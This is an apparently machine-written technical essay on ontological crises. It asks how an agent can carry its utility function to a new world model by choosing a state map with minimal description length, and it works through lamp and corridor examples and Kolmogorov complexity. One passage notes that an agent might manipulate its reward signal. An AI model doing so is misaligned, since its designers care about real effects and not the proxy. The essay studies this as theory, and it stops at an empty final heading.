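# Choosing maps between world models by description length

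## World models, maps between them and code lengths

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of the world, consisting of the states the world could be in, rules for how actions change the state, and rules for what the agent will observe. Its goal is often a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in the model. If the agent adopts a model with different states, it cannot rank its options until it has translated its utility function to the new states. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model.

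One way to carry the goal across is to map the states of one model to the states of the other. Usually many maps are possible. One proposal is to choose the map with the shortest total description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down both the map and any information in the new model that the old model and the map don't provide.

### Ontological crises

M0 is the model in which the designers wrote the goal, and M1 is the model the agent now believes. In de Blanc's example, M0 is classical physics and the goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, M1, which may not refer to atoms. The agent now predicts better but can no longer tell which of the predicted outcomes count as the right temperature.

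The same problem arises for agents that learn their models from scratch. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers the goal "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which assumes that something in the learned model will match "John Smith" and something else will match his health, but neither match is guaranteed. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats de Blanc's crises as an especially interesting case of the wider problem of translating between models at different levels that do not match.

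An agent would not need a map if its utility function were defined over its percepts alone, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever the agent believes causes them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, one the agent may try to manipulate.

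Another view is that the agent should never leave its old model. If its hypotheses and its utility function both use the states of M0, the utility function always applies without translation. New evidence then leads to strange hypotheses instead of new states. Faced with quantum experiments, an agent that can only believe in classical atoms might conclude that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's sensors. The goal is still well defined, but it now concerns the atoms of that imagined outer world, which are not what the designers meant. A softer version lets the agent predict with any model but assign value only in the old concepts. This still seems to need a map, because the agent has to work out what its new predictions mean in the old terms.

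### Finite state models and the direction of the map

A finite state model, as De Blanc defines it, has n hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading with probabilities that depend on the new state. Each action x has an n × n transition matrix T^x, in which each column gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the n states. The matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The actions and readings belong to the agent's body, so they are the same in M0 and M1.

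In a made-up example, an agent starts with a model M0 in which a lamp is off or on and the only action is to press a button. A press always turns an unlit lamp on, and turns a lit lamp off half the time. The sensor reads "dark" or "lit". After many presses, the agent notices that the readings always repeat the sequence lit, lit, dark. It adopts M1, in which the lamp has three states (off, dim, bright) and each press moves it one step round the cycle. M1 is deterministic, but it has no state "on", which the agent's goal was defined using, with U(on) = 1 and U(off) = 0.

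The map φ runs from the new model to the old one, which can look backwards at first. The reason is simply that the functions have to compose. U takes a state of M0 and returns a number, so if φ takes a state of M1 and returns a state of M0, then

U'(s) = U(φ(s))

is a utility function on M1. With φ(off) = off and φ(dim) = φ(bright) = on, both lit states get utility 1. A function in the other direction would have to pick either dim or bright as the image of "on", and the state it passed over would have no utility at all. It could also send two old states with different utilities to a single new state, which would then have two.

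De Blanc allows φ to be random. φ then maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and can be written as a matrix with one row per old state and one column per new state. If dim corresponds to "on" with probability one half, U'(dim) is the expected utility, 0.5.

De Blanc wants φ to meet three requirements. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that some one-to-one relabelling of states turns one into the other, φ should be an isomorphism. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. The third requirement matters most in practice, because an agent would have no reason to switch to a model that merely relabelled the old one. De Blanc argues that it is relevant because both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and therefore the other. This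 is plausible for small corrections but less convincing for the change from classical to quantum physics, where the models may agree closely on what the agent has observed and differ greatly in their inner parts, where the goal may lie. De Blanc measures how close the models are to isomorphic by how well each can reproduce the other's predictions.

### Why prediction may not single out a map

Suppose the lamp is in a closed cupboard, so that the sensor always reads "dark", and the agent has the same two models as before. The natural map sends the new state "off" to the old state "off". Another map sends dim to "off" and the other two states to "on". Under this second map, a press from dim always leads to a state that counts as "on". A press from off leads to a state that counts as "off", and a press from bright leads to one that counts as "on", which matches the half-and-half behaviour in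 M0. This map fits every prediction exactly as well as the natural one, but an agent that used it would give full utility to a lamp that is off. A third map, which sends bright to "off" and the other two states to "on", fits equally well.

No rule that meets de Blanc's first requirement can distinguish among these three, because they differ only by a rotation of M1's labels. A preference for simplicity cannot distinguish among them either, unless something outside the two models breaks the symmetry.

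Suppose M0 contains a coin in a sealed box, heads or tails, and M1 has 1,000 microscopic states for the box, none of which affects any reading or changes under any action. Every way of sorting the 1,000 states into heads and tails then predicts the observations perfectly, and there are 2^1000 ways. A few of them can be stated briefly, such as "heads if the side with the face points up". Nearly all the others require a list that assigns heads or tails to each state separately. A simplicity rule looks attractive in this situation, and milder cases are easy to find. For example, in the corridor on which de Blanc tried his method, the sensors give the same reading in every middle square.

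The best-developed rule of this kind is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which selects the hypothesis with the shorter description when two fit the data equally well. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, insists that this is a strategy for learning from limited data rather than a belief that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The strategy is useful in statistics because overcomplicated hypotheses tend to predict unseen data badly. This justification doesn't help choose between maps that agree on every prediction, since they also agree on unseen data. Anyone who applies MDL to such maps needs another reason to think that the shorter map is the one the designers intended.

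### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each object in some set, and the object's code length is the length of its string in bits. The theory uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald's example is a = 0, b = 10, c = 11. The message 01011 can only be read as 0, 10, 11, or abc, so the codewords need no separators between them. If the codeword for c were 01, the message 010 could mean either ab or ca.

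A prefix code can have only a few short codewords. The Kraft inequality gives the exact limit. A prefix code with codeword lengths l1, l2, ... exists if and only if the sum of the terms 2^(−l) is at most 1. This inequality is the basis for most of what follows in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004). Lengths 1, 2, 2 are possible because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, which is exactly the limit. No prefix code has lengths 1, 1, 2, because their sum is 1.25.

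Code lengths and probabilities can be converted into each other. For any distribution P there is a prefix code in which x has length −log2 P(x), rounded up to a whole number. The theory drops the rounding and allows fractions of a bit. Conversely, every prefix code defines a distribution that gives x probability 2^−L(x), where L(x) is the code length of x, though these probabilities may sum to less than 1. A probability of 1/2 corresponds to one bit, 1/4 to two bits, and 1/1000 to about ten. A difference of ten bits between two descriptions therefore corresponds to odds of about a thousand to one.

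If a, b and c occur with frequencies 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the code above uses 1.5 bits per symbol on average, and no other prefix code has a lower average. But using a code doesn't require assuming that a random process produced the data. We can likewise rewrite a code over maps as a probability distribution over maps without assuming that a map was drawn at random.

### A two-part code

Take a sequence of coin tosses in which one toss in five comes up 1. A literal copy costs one bit per toss. A two-part code first states a hypothesis H, here the bias of the coin, and then the data D in a code suited to that hypothesis. MDL in its simplest form picks the H that minimises

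L(H) + L(D|H),

where L stands for code length. Grünwald states the bias by giving the number of 1s. For n tosses that number lies between 0 and n, so it takes log2(n + 1) bits. With a bias of 1/5, each 1 then costs log2 5 ≈ 2.32 bits and each 0 costs log2(5/4) ≈ 0.32 bits. That comes to about 0.72 bits per toss.

| Tosses | Literal copy (bits) | Bias, L(H) | Tosses given the bias, L(D\|H) | Two-part total |
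|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.7 | 72.2 | 78.9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 7,219.3 | 7,232.6 |

Stating the coin's bias clearly shortens the total description of a hundred tosses, but not of ten. Including L(H) in the total also guards against overfitting. A hypothesis that contains the whole sequence makes L(D|H) zero, but L(H) then includes all of the sequence's bits.

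Grünwald argues that −log2 P(D|H) is in a sense the only reasonable code length for the data, but he finds no such guideline for the hypothesis within the two-part method. For instance, stating the bias more coarsely roughly halves the bits needed to describe it and increases the data's code length very little. In the application to world models, the map takes the place of the hypothesis, and the second part is the residual, the information still needed to recover M1 from M0 and the map.

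### Shortest programs

The most general description of an object is a computer program that prints it. We use a fixed universal computer, whose programs form a prefix code, as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts on this machine. Changing the reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, but this can change which of two close total code lengths is smaller.

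A very short program can print a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001. If the string instead records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, its shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string, because short programs, like short codewords, are scarce. The chance that the program is more than 20 bits shorter than the string is below one in a million.

If we also give the machine y as input, a shorter program may be enough to print x. The conditional complexity K(x|y) counts the bits in the shortest one that works. It can differ greatly from K(y|x). For example, let x be 10,000 random bits and y its first half. Then K(y|x) is tiny, because the program only has to print the first half of its input, while K(x|y) is about 5,000 bits.

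A two-part code describes x by stating a distribution P and then encoding x with it, so K(x) is at most K(P) − log2 P(x), plus a small term. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) presents MDL as choosing the P that minimizes this bound.

No program computes K. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives a short proof modelled on Berry's paradox, the puzzle about "the smallest number not definable in under twelve words". Suppose a program did compute K, and let L(n) be the least number whose complexity is at least 2n. A fixed program of length c could then find L(n) from n, and n takes at most n bits to write, so K(L(n)) ≤ n + c. But K(L(n)) ≥ 2n by definition, so 2n ≤ n + c, which is false once n exceeds c.

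We cannot compute K(x) by running every program up to a certain length and keeping the shortest that prints x, because some programs never halt and no general procedure can identify them. For the plain variant of K, whose programs need not form a prefix code, *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) proves the stronger result that any program that gives a value of K for infinitely many strings must get at least one value wrong, even if it is allowed to give no answer for the other strings.

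K(x) can be approximated from above by running the candidate programs for n steps each, recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far, and increasing n. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) shows, again for the plain variant, that this value never rises and reaches the true one after finitely many steps, but nobody can tell in general when it has done so. Any program that prints x gives an upper bound on K(x), but if the shortest known programs for two objects have 900 and 950 bits, the object with the 900-bit program is not necessarily the simpler one.

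One identity recurs whenever a description has parts. The chain rule says that

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x)

up to a term that grows like the logarithm of the complexities: to describe a pair, describe x and then describe y with the help of x. For the random string and its first half this gives 10,000 plus almost nothing. Starting from the half gives 5,000 plus 5,000, the same total.

The logarithmic term comes from a difference between x and its shortest program, x*. As Grünwald and Vitányi explain, x* carries slightly more information than x, because its length is K(x), which no program can compute from x alone. The rule holds up to a constant when x* is given as input, but when only x is given, the description may also have to state K(x). For an x of complexity one million, that takes about 30 bits in their standard code for integers, which is negligible compared with a million bits but corresponds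 to odds of about a billion to one.

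## The objective: bits for the map plus bits for what it leaves unexplained

With the map as the hypothesis and the new model as the data, a candidate map φ has the two-part code length

L(φ) = L(map) + L(M1 | M0, φ),

where the second term is the residual. The agent adopts the map with the lowest total.

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) explain two-part codes with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who agree on a code beforehand. Alice wants to send a list of labels for inputs they both already have, so the inputs add no bits to the message. In our case, they share the old model, M0, instead of the inputs. Only Alice has the new model, M1, and she sends a map followed by whatever else Bob needs to rebuild M1.

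Most cases lie between two extremes. A map that sends every new state to the same old state takes few bits to describe, but Bob learns almost nothing from it, so Alice still has to send nearly all of M1. At the other extreme, M1 is just M0 with its states relabelled, and the right map leaves no residual, so Alice only has to send the relabelling.

### Codes for the two terms

L(map) is undefined until someone chooses a set of candidate maps and a code for them. *Beyond linear regression* (2022), a paper on the maps neuroscientists fit between brain recordings and other variables, calls this the main limitation of description length as a measure of a map's complexity. A simple choice is to give every function from new states to old states a code of the same length. With n1 new states and n0 old ones, there are n0^n1 functions, so each takes n1 × log2 n0 bits. The lamp has three new states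 and two old ones, so its map takes three bits. Random maps also require choosing how precisely to state their probabilities, which can take infinitely many values. Stating one to the nearest thousandth takes about ten bits.

The length of the residual also depends on our choices, though this is less obvious. A statistical hypothesis gives the data a probability, which fixes the length of the second part, but φ only pairs each new state with an old one. It gives no probabilities to the transition tables that M1 might have. We have to add a rule that predicts M1 from M0 and φ, and a number of bits to count for each place where the prediction is wrong.

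### What the residual describes

"M1 given M0 and φ" could refer to M1's tables, its predictions, or the agent's actual history. The best map can depend on which is meant.

**Tables.** Alice sends the transition and sensor matrices themselves, and uses M0 and φ to shorten them. The survey *Graph Summarization Methods and Applications* (2016) describes a very similar method for compressing graphs, by Navlakha and colleagues, which merges nodes into groups. One edge between two groups stands for all the edges between their members, and a list of corrections adds or removes single edges to recover the original graph exactly. The method keeps merging as long as the summary and the corrections together get shorter. A map that merges states is a summary of this kind, and its residual is the list of corrections.

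*Graph Similarity Description* (Coupette and Vreeken, 2021) compares two graphs by finding a common model and the transformations that turn it into a model of each graph. The common model is built from a few simple patterns, such as cliques (groups of nodes that nearly all connect to each other). The method minimises the total bits for the common model, the transformations and whatever they leave unexplained in the two graphs. This total doesn't include bits for matching individual nodes, because any such matching is given as input. An agent changing its world model has to find that matching, which is φ.

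In a table every entry counts the same, whether the agent visits the state daily or never.

**Predictions.** Suppose that outcomes follow the probabilities P given by M1, but Bob uses a code built for the probabilities Q that he works out from M0 and φ. By what Grünwald calls the information inequality, Bob's code is longer on average than one built for P, unless Q equals P. The expected excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

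D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log2 (P(x)/Q(x)).

It is zero when Q equals P, and infinite when Q gives probability zero to something that can happen under P.

The lamp's natural map sends "off" to "off" and both lit states to "on". After a press from "off", M0 correctly gives the reading "lit" probability 1, so the excess is zero. After a press from "dim" or "bright", M0 gives each reading probability one half, while M1 gives the actual reading probability 1, so the excess is one bit. A full cycle of three presses therefore takes two more bits to encode than it would with a code built for M1.

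The lamp visits its three states equally often, so we weight them equally in the average. In a model with several actions, the average depends on what the agent does, so we need either a policy or a convention such as counting every state and action once.

**Histories.** Alice could instead send the agent's actual sequence of readings. For 3,000 presses of the lamp, a code based on M0 and the natural map takes 2,000 bits, while a code based on M1 needs only the starting state. Alice sends the map once but sends the excess bits at every step. Suppose one map takes 100 more bits to describe than another but saves a hundredth of a bit per press. Using it makes the total message longer after 1,000 presses but shorter after 100,000. The agent could therefore change its map, and with it its goal, just because its history has grown, even though neither model has changed.

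Long histories can make the choice of code matter less. Grünwald notes that for a wide variety of model classes, two-part MDL selects the true hypothesis with any fixed code for the hypotheses, given enough data. M1's tables don't grow, so if the residual describes the tables, the code for maps continues to matter. It also continues to matter, however much data there is, when maps make the same predictions, like those for the lamp in the closed cupboard.

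Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, uses code lengths of histories to choose a different kind of map. His Φ takes everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward, and returns one of a small number of states. Its cost is the code length of the resulting state sequence, plus that of the rewards given the states, plus a charge for Φ itself. In his worked example the observations are fair coin flips, and the last two flips determine the reward, a number from 0 to 3. He compares maps that keep the last k flips. Up to a constant, the costs after n steps are:

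| Flips kept | Cost in bits | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2n + 1.5 log2 n | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2n + 4 log2(n/2) | 2,036 |
| 2 | n + 12 log2(n/4) | 1,096 |

Keeping one flip is slightly worse than keeping none, because it takes one bit fewer per step to describe the rewards but one more to describe the states. Keeping two makes the reward certain. The logarithmic terms count the bits needed to state the transition and reward probabilities, and because of them the two-flip map gives a shorter total description only after about 25 steps.

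Hutter counts zero bits for Φ in this example, and says that we may drop this term whenever the candidates form a small class of reasonably simple maps. In general, he includes it to choose between maps that agree on the history so far but would differ on longer ones. The term isn't strictly part of the code, because a receiver can decode the states and rewards without knowing Φ. In contrast, when Alice sends M1, Bob can't decode the message without φ. The later *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses MDL to choose such maps, and trades the error in predicted returns against the complexity of the map. In both works, the agent's rewards determine which details are worth keeping, whereas the objective L(φ) doesn't include the utility function.

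### De Blanc's criterion

De Blanc's criterion is a residual of the predictive kind, with no charge for the map. Besides φ he fits a second random map, from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. To predict the effect of an action x in M1, the agent translates its new state into M0 with φ, applies the old transition matrix T0^x, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to what T1^x gives. He asks for the same in the other direction, and also wants the two models to agree about sensor readings. The quantity to minimise, over φ and φ⁻¹ together, is

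Σx D(T1^x ‖ φ⁻¹ T0^x φ) + D(A1 ‖ A0 φ) + Σx D(T0^x ‖ φ T1^x φ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1 φ⁻¹).

Here D sums the divergences of the columns, so each state and action counts once. The sensor terms follow de Blanc's text, where he wants A0φ to be close to A1. His printed formula has φ⁻¹A0φ instead, which can't be right because φ⁻¹ and A0 can't be multiplied. In his example, φ⁻¹ has four columns and A0 has three rows.

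The example is a corridor that the agent at first believes to have four squares. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for φ and φ⁻¹ by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making changes that improve the score. The program found several local optima, and this was the best φ from ten runs:

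| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle square corresponds to old square 2 or old square 3 with almost equal probability. The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand square and 0 everywhere else, which is the answer de Blanc finds most intuitive. He would also accept a goal one step short of the end, though he finds it a little less plausible. Putting his rounded matrices back into the criterion leaves about 9.9 bits, almost all of them from the transitions.

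This supports the criterion less than it appears to, because the sensor term D(A1 ‖ A0φ) is enough to fix the goal. Only the right-hand square gives the reading "right end", so the term is zero only if φ sends new square 5, and no other square, to old square 4. The transition terms then determine how φ maps the middle squares, which all count the same toward the goal. A harder test would put the goal on one of these middle squares, since they all give the agent the same sensor reading.

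For the corridor, φ and φ⁻¹ have 31 free numbers between them, and the criterion doesn't count the bits needed to state any of them. If it did, the agent would do better to replace 0.503 with one half, which takes fewer bits to state and predicts practically as well. The omission matters more for the coin in the sealed box, where de Blanc's criterion gives the same score to every way of sorting the microscopic states into two equal halves. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), which studies maps from detailed causal models to coarser ones, also doesn't count the bits needed to state the map. It allows any map that reaches every part of the coarse model, and judges maps only by an error measure, which is a distance or divergence.

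### The corridor in bits

De Blanc did not count the bits for a map, but his corridor is small enough to count them by hand. Number the squares from left to right, 1 to 4 in M0 and 1 to 5 in M1. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed that M1 has five squares and that nothing in it is random. To send M1 without using M0, Alice has to state where each of the ten transitions lands (five squares, two actions), at log2 5 ≈ 2.32 bits each, and which of the three readings each square gives, at log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits each. The total is 31.14 bits.

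Now suppose Alice uses one of four maps. Each keeps the squares in order and merges one adjacent pair, so naming one takes two bits. Bob uses the map to guess M1. To guess where a step from a new square lands, he looks up the corresponding old square and takes the step in M0. Alice then corrects his mistakes. For the transitions, she sends the number of exceptions (0 to 10), their positions among the ten, and the correct old square for each, out of the three Bob didn't guess. For the readings, she sends the number of exceptions (0 to 5), their positions, and the correct reading for each, out of the two remaining. The number of bits needed to send the positions of k exceptions among n entries is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose k things from n, which is also how Coupette and Vreeken code the nodes that belong to a clique.

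If a step lands on an old square that stands for a merged pair, Bob also needs one bit to know which of the two new squares it is. Exactly two transitions land on each square of the corridor, so this always comes to four bits.

Suppose the map merges new squares 4 and 5 into old square 4. A step left from new square 5 lands on new square 4, which also corresponds to old square 4. But in M0 a step left from old square 4 leads to old square 3, so this is an exception. New square 4 also gives the reading "neither end", where Bob expects "right end". That makes one transition exception and one sensor exception. Merging new squares 1 and 2 gives the mirror-image exceptions at the left end.

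If the map instead merges squares 2 and 3, all the readings are right because both squares are in the middle. There are two transition exceptions, the step right from 2 to 3 and the step left from 3 to 2. Both steps stay within a single old square, whereas in M0 they would lead out of it. Merging squares 3 and 4 works the same way.

| Bits for | Merging an end pair | Merging an inner pair |
|---|---|---|
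| Naming the map | 2 | 2 |
| Number of transition exceptions | 3.459 | 3.459 |
| Their positions | 3.322 | 5.492 |
| Correct old squares | 1.585 | 3.170 |
| Number of sensor exceptions | 2.585 | 2.585 |
| Their positions | 2.322 | 0 |
| Correct readings | 1 | 0 |
| Position inside the merged pair | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **20.27** | **20.71** |

With any of these maps, the old model saves Alice more than ten bits, but the choice between the maps depends on a difference of only 0.43 bits. That difference corresponds to odds of 1.35 to 1, and another reasonable way of listing the exceptions could reverse it.

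Those 0.43 bits affect the goal. If squares 4 and 5 both correspond to old square 4, then both have utility 1, and an agent coming from the left has no reason to take the last step. The other three maps, including the one that merges squares 1 and 2, give utility 1 to square 5 alone. Merging squares 1 and 2 ties exactly with merging squares 4 and 5. So the objective rejects the two inner merges, both of which give de Blanc's preferred answer, and leaves a tie between two maps that give the agent different goal squares.

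De Blanc's criterion favours the inner merges instead. A map that merges squares 4 and 5 gives probability 1 to a wrong reading at square 4, which makes the divergence infinite. Listing that mistake as an exception, with its position and correction, takes 3.32 bits. The inner merges make no sensor mistakes and have a finite score if φ⁻¹ is suitable. De Blanc's best φ is almost exactly an even mixture of the two. All four maps take the same number of bits to name, so the ranking here depends on what we take the residual to describe.

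Suppose instead that the residual describes the agent's history, and that the agent has only walked among the first three squares. It has never stepped left from square 5 or seen the reading at square 4, so the map that merges those squares and blurs the goal has made no mistakes yet.

Two bits are enough to specify the map only if we assume that it keeps the squares in order and merges just one adjacent pair. There are 4^5 = 1,024 functions from five squares to four, and a code that treats them all equally uses ten bits for each. The totals then rise by eight bits, to 28.27 and 28.71, and the best saving over sending M1 outright falls from 10.87 bits to 2.87. The two end merges still have the shortest total descriptions of all 1,024 maps, because every other map has at least two transition exceptions.

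The assumption saves many more bits in a longer corridor. If the agent finds 101 squares where it expected 100, naming the merged pair takes less than seven bits, while the uniform code over all functions takes about 671. But each code gives all its candidates codewords of the same length, so L(map) doesn't affect which map is chosen. It only affects whether using a map takes fewer bits than sending M1 outright. Simplicity can affect the choice of map only if the code gives some candidates shorter codewords than others.

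## Why unrestricted programs leave the map undetermined

The totals for the corridor depended on choices we made by hand, such as how to name a map and how to list exceptions. Kolmogorov complexity seems to remove these choices, because the shortest program can use any regularity at all. The objective then becomes

K(φ) + K(M1|M0, φ).

But if we put no limits on the programs for the map and the residual, a map that ignores the new state scores as well as any other, to within a constant.

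### A constant map reaches the minimum

To find the lowest possible total, take the shortest program for φ and append the shortest program that builds M1 from M0 and φ. The programs form a prefix code, so the machine can tell where the first one ends. Together with a fixed instruction to run one after the other, they make up a single program that builds M1 from M0, and no such program is shorter than K(M1|M0). If the fixed instruction takes c bits, then

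K(φ) + K(M1|M0, φ) ≥ K(M1|M0) − c

for every map φ.

Suppose φ sends every new state to the first state of M0. The program for φ takes only a few bits. The residual program can build M1 from M0 in K(M1|M0) bits without using the map, so the total is K(M1|M0) plus a constant, and no other map can give a total that is shorter by more than a constant. But the translated utility U(φ(s)) is the same at every state, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

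Suppose M1 takes 10,000 bits on its own and 6,000 bits given M0, and the shortest program for the intended map takes 400 bits. The residual then takes at least 5,600 bits, up to an additive constant, and reaches that minimum only if all 400 bits of the map also help to describe M1. At best, the intended map and its residual total about 6,000 bits, roughly the same as with the constant map.

The chain rule tells us how far above the minimum any given map is. If M0 is available throughout, describing φ and then M1 takes as many bits as describing M1 and then φ, so

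K(φ|M0) + K(M1|M0, φ) = K(M1|M0) + K(φ|M0, M1)

up to a logarithmic term. The last term is the excess, and it counts the bits of the map that neither model supplies. (The objective has K(φ) where this equation has K(φ|M0), which adds any bits that the map shares with M0.) A patternless way of sorting the 1,000 microscopic states of the sealed coin has an excess of about 1,000 bits, so the objective still rules it out. But the excess is close to zero for every map that a short program can compute from the two models. "Heads if the side with the face points up" and the opposite rule both qualify.

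### Access to M0 only through the map

The constant map does well because the residual program can use M0 directly. An obvious fix is to replace the program's access to M0 with a table of what the map reveals about M0. For each new state s, the table would list the readings M0 predicts in φ(s). For each pair of new states s and s', it would list the probability that an action leads from φ(s) to φ(s'). Under the constant map, the table describes only one old state. The residual then takes close to 10,000 bits, and the constant map loses by about 4,000 bits.

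A map can put all of M0 into the table without matching any states correctly. If M1 has at least as many states as M0, we can number the states of both models and let φ send each new state to the old state with the same number, and any remaining new states to old state 1. Stating this map takes a few bits plus the bits needed to write the number of old states, which is about thirty bits for a million states. One corner of the table is then an exact copy of M0. The residual program can extract this copy and continue as if it had been given M0 directly, so the total is back to about 6,000 bits. No map can bring the total below the old minimum, because anyone who has M0 and φ can compute the table, so the table gives the residual program no extra information.

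This map depends on how we number the states, which de Blanc's first requirement forbids. But a program could order the states by a quantity computed from the models themselves, such as how often the agent visits each state.

We can also spoil a good map. If we take the corridor map that merges new squares 2 and 3 and then reverse the old squares, so that 1 trades places with 4 and 2 with 3, the agent's goal ends up at the left-hand end of the corridor. The residual program starts by undoing the reversal, and the two reversals together take perhaps a few dozen bits. That is a lot for a model as small as the corridor but very little for one of 10,000 bits. A good map will usually have a slightly shorter total than its reversal, but to be chosen it must also have a shorter total than maps like the numbered one, which are already within a few dozen bits of the minimum.

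Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, find the same problem in inferring what a person wants from what the person does. They split a policy, which gives the person's action in each state, into a reward function and a "planner" that turns rewards into actions. No pair that produces the policy is much simpler than the policy itself, and some trivial pairs come close to this minimum. In one of them, the reward is always zero and the planner outputs the policy whatever the reward is, much as our residual program ignores the constant map. We can also turn any sensible pair into another of similar complexity by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back.

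Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need additional "normative assumptions" that we can't get from observation. They also concede that their result fails in some programming languages, for example one that encodes the sensible pair as the single digit 0. We could likewise choose a reference machine with the intended map built in, but only if we already knew the map.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

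Kolmogorov studied two-part codes of this kind in the 1970s, in a field that *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) calls algorithmic statistics. The data are a single string x, and a model is a finite set S of strings that includes x. The code first states S, which takes K(S) bits, and then the position of x in a list of the members of S, which takes log2|S| bits. The total is never less than K(x) minus a constant. If the total is as low as K(x), S is called a sufficient statistic, and the simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic. For each α, Kolmogorov's structure function gives the smallest log2|S| among models that take at most α bits to state.

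For example, let x be 5,000 random bits followed by 5,000 zeros. Ignoring logarithmic terms, some of its models are:

| Strings in the set | K(S) | log2\|S\| | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 10,000 bits | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Those that end in 5,000 zeros | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Those that also begin with the first 2,000 bits of x | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Only x | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

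The last three sets all reach the minimum. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, show that in general, once the model is as complex as the minimal sufficient statistic, the total stays at K(x) and any further bits in the model only describe noise. Models with the same total may even share no information. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, give the example of a random string with two models of equal complexity and size, one containing all strings with its left half and the other all strings with its right half.

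The usual way to break such ties is to take the simplest model that reaches the minimum, which for maps would be the constant map. *Meaningful Information*, by Vitányi, proves a very similar result for strings. If any program can serve as the model, the model can be a universal computer, which takes a constant number of bits to state, and the second part of the code can be a program for the string. Every string then has the same uninformative model. Vitányi avoids this by only allowing models that halt on every input, which excludes universal computers. This rule doesn't help with maps, because the constant map halts on every input. The universal computer is in the residual, since K(M1|M0, φ) is defined as the length of the shortest program that outputs M1 on a universal computer, given M0 and φ.

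### Models that count halting programs

When the models are finite sets, the second part of the code is only a position in a list, but even this restriction on the residual is too loose.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the total can fall in almost any pattern as we allow more complex models. For example, there are 10,000-bit strings for which every model of less than about 3,000 bits gives a total of about 10,000, while a slightly more complex model gives 5,000. If world models were like this, we could try every map of up to 2,900 bits and still not know how much another hundred bits might reduce the total.

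Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, argues that we will never come across such strings. To see why, let k be K(x), run all programs of up to k bits in parallel, and list each string when a program first prints it. Suppose x appears early, before most of the list. It then belongs to a large block at the start of the list. Describing the block takes only a few bits and giving x's position in it takes nearly k, so the total is about k and the block is a sufficient statistic. But all we learn about x from the block is that some program of at most k bits prints it fairly early. Everything else about x is in its position, just as everything about M1 is in the residual when we use the constant map.

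If x appears late on the list, it belongs to a smaller block, and stating the block's position takes more bits. These bits are the first bits of the total number of strings on the list, a number that no program can compute from k. Anyone who knew this total could run the programs until that many strings had appeared, and would then know that none of the programs still running will ever print a new one. So the total contains information about the halting problem, the problem of telling which programs eventually stop.

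Vereshchagin and Shen show that such a block of complexity i contains essentially the same information as the number of strings of complexity at most i. Two unrelated recordings can have the same model, which they say "looks like a failure", since we might hope that the minimal sufficient statistic of a digitised, scratched old recording would be the clean recording, with the scratches left to the second part. Bauwens (2009), in *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models*, proves that the minimal sufficient statistic of x can be used to solve the halting problem for all programs up to a length that increases with the time needed to find a shortest program for x. But Bauwens also constructs strings whose minimal sufficient statistics contain a lot of information unrelated to halting.

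Epstein uses the result that the complexity of x's minimal sufficient statistic is at most about the amount of information x contains about the halting problem. Under Levin's Independence Postulate, no string we can find in the physical world contains more than a negligible amount of this information, so for every such string the total falls to about K(x) almost immediately and then stays flat. Vereshchagin and Shen show, without the postulate, that a random process is very unlikely to produce a string with no simple sufficient statistic.

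World models are unlikely to be exceptions. An agent gets M1 by running a learning program on its observations. Epstein cites a result that running a program f adds at most about K(f) bits of information about halting, so unless the learning program is very complex, the minimal sufficient statistic of M1 will be nearly empty.

### Programs that do not halt on every state

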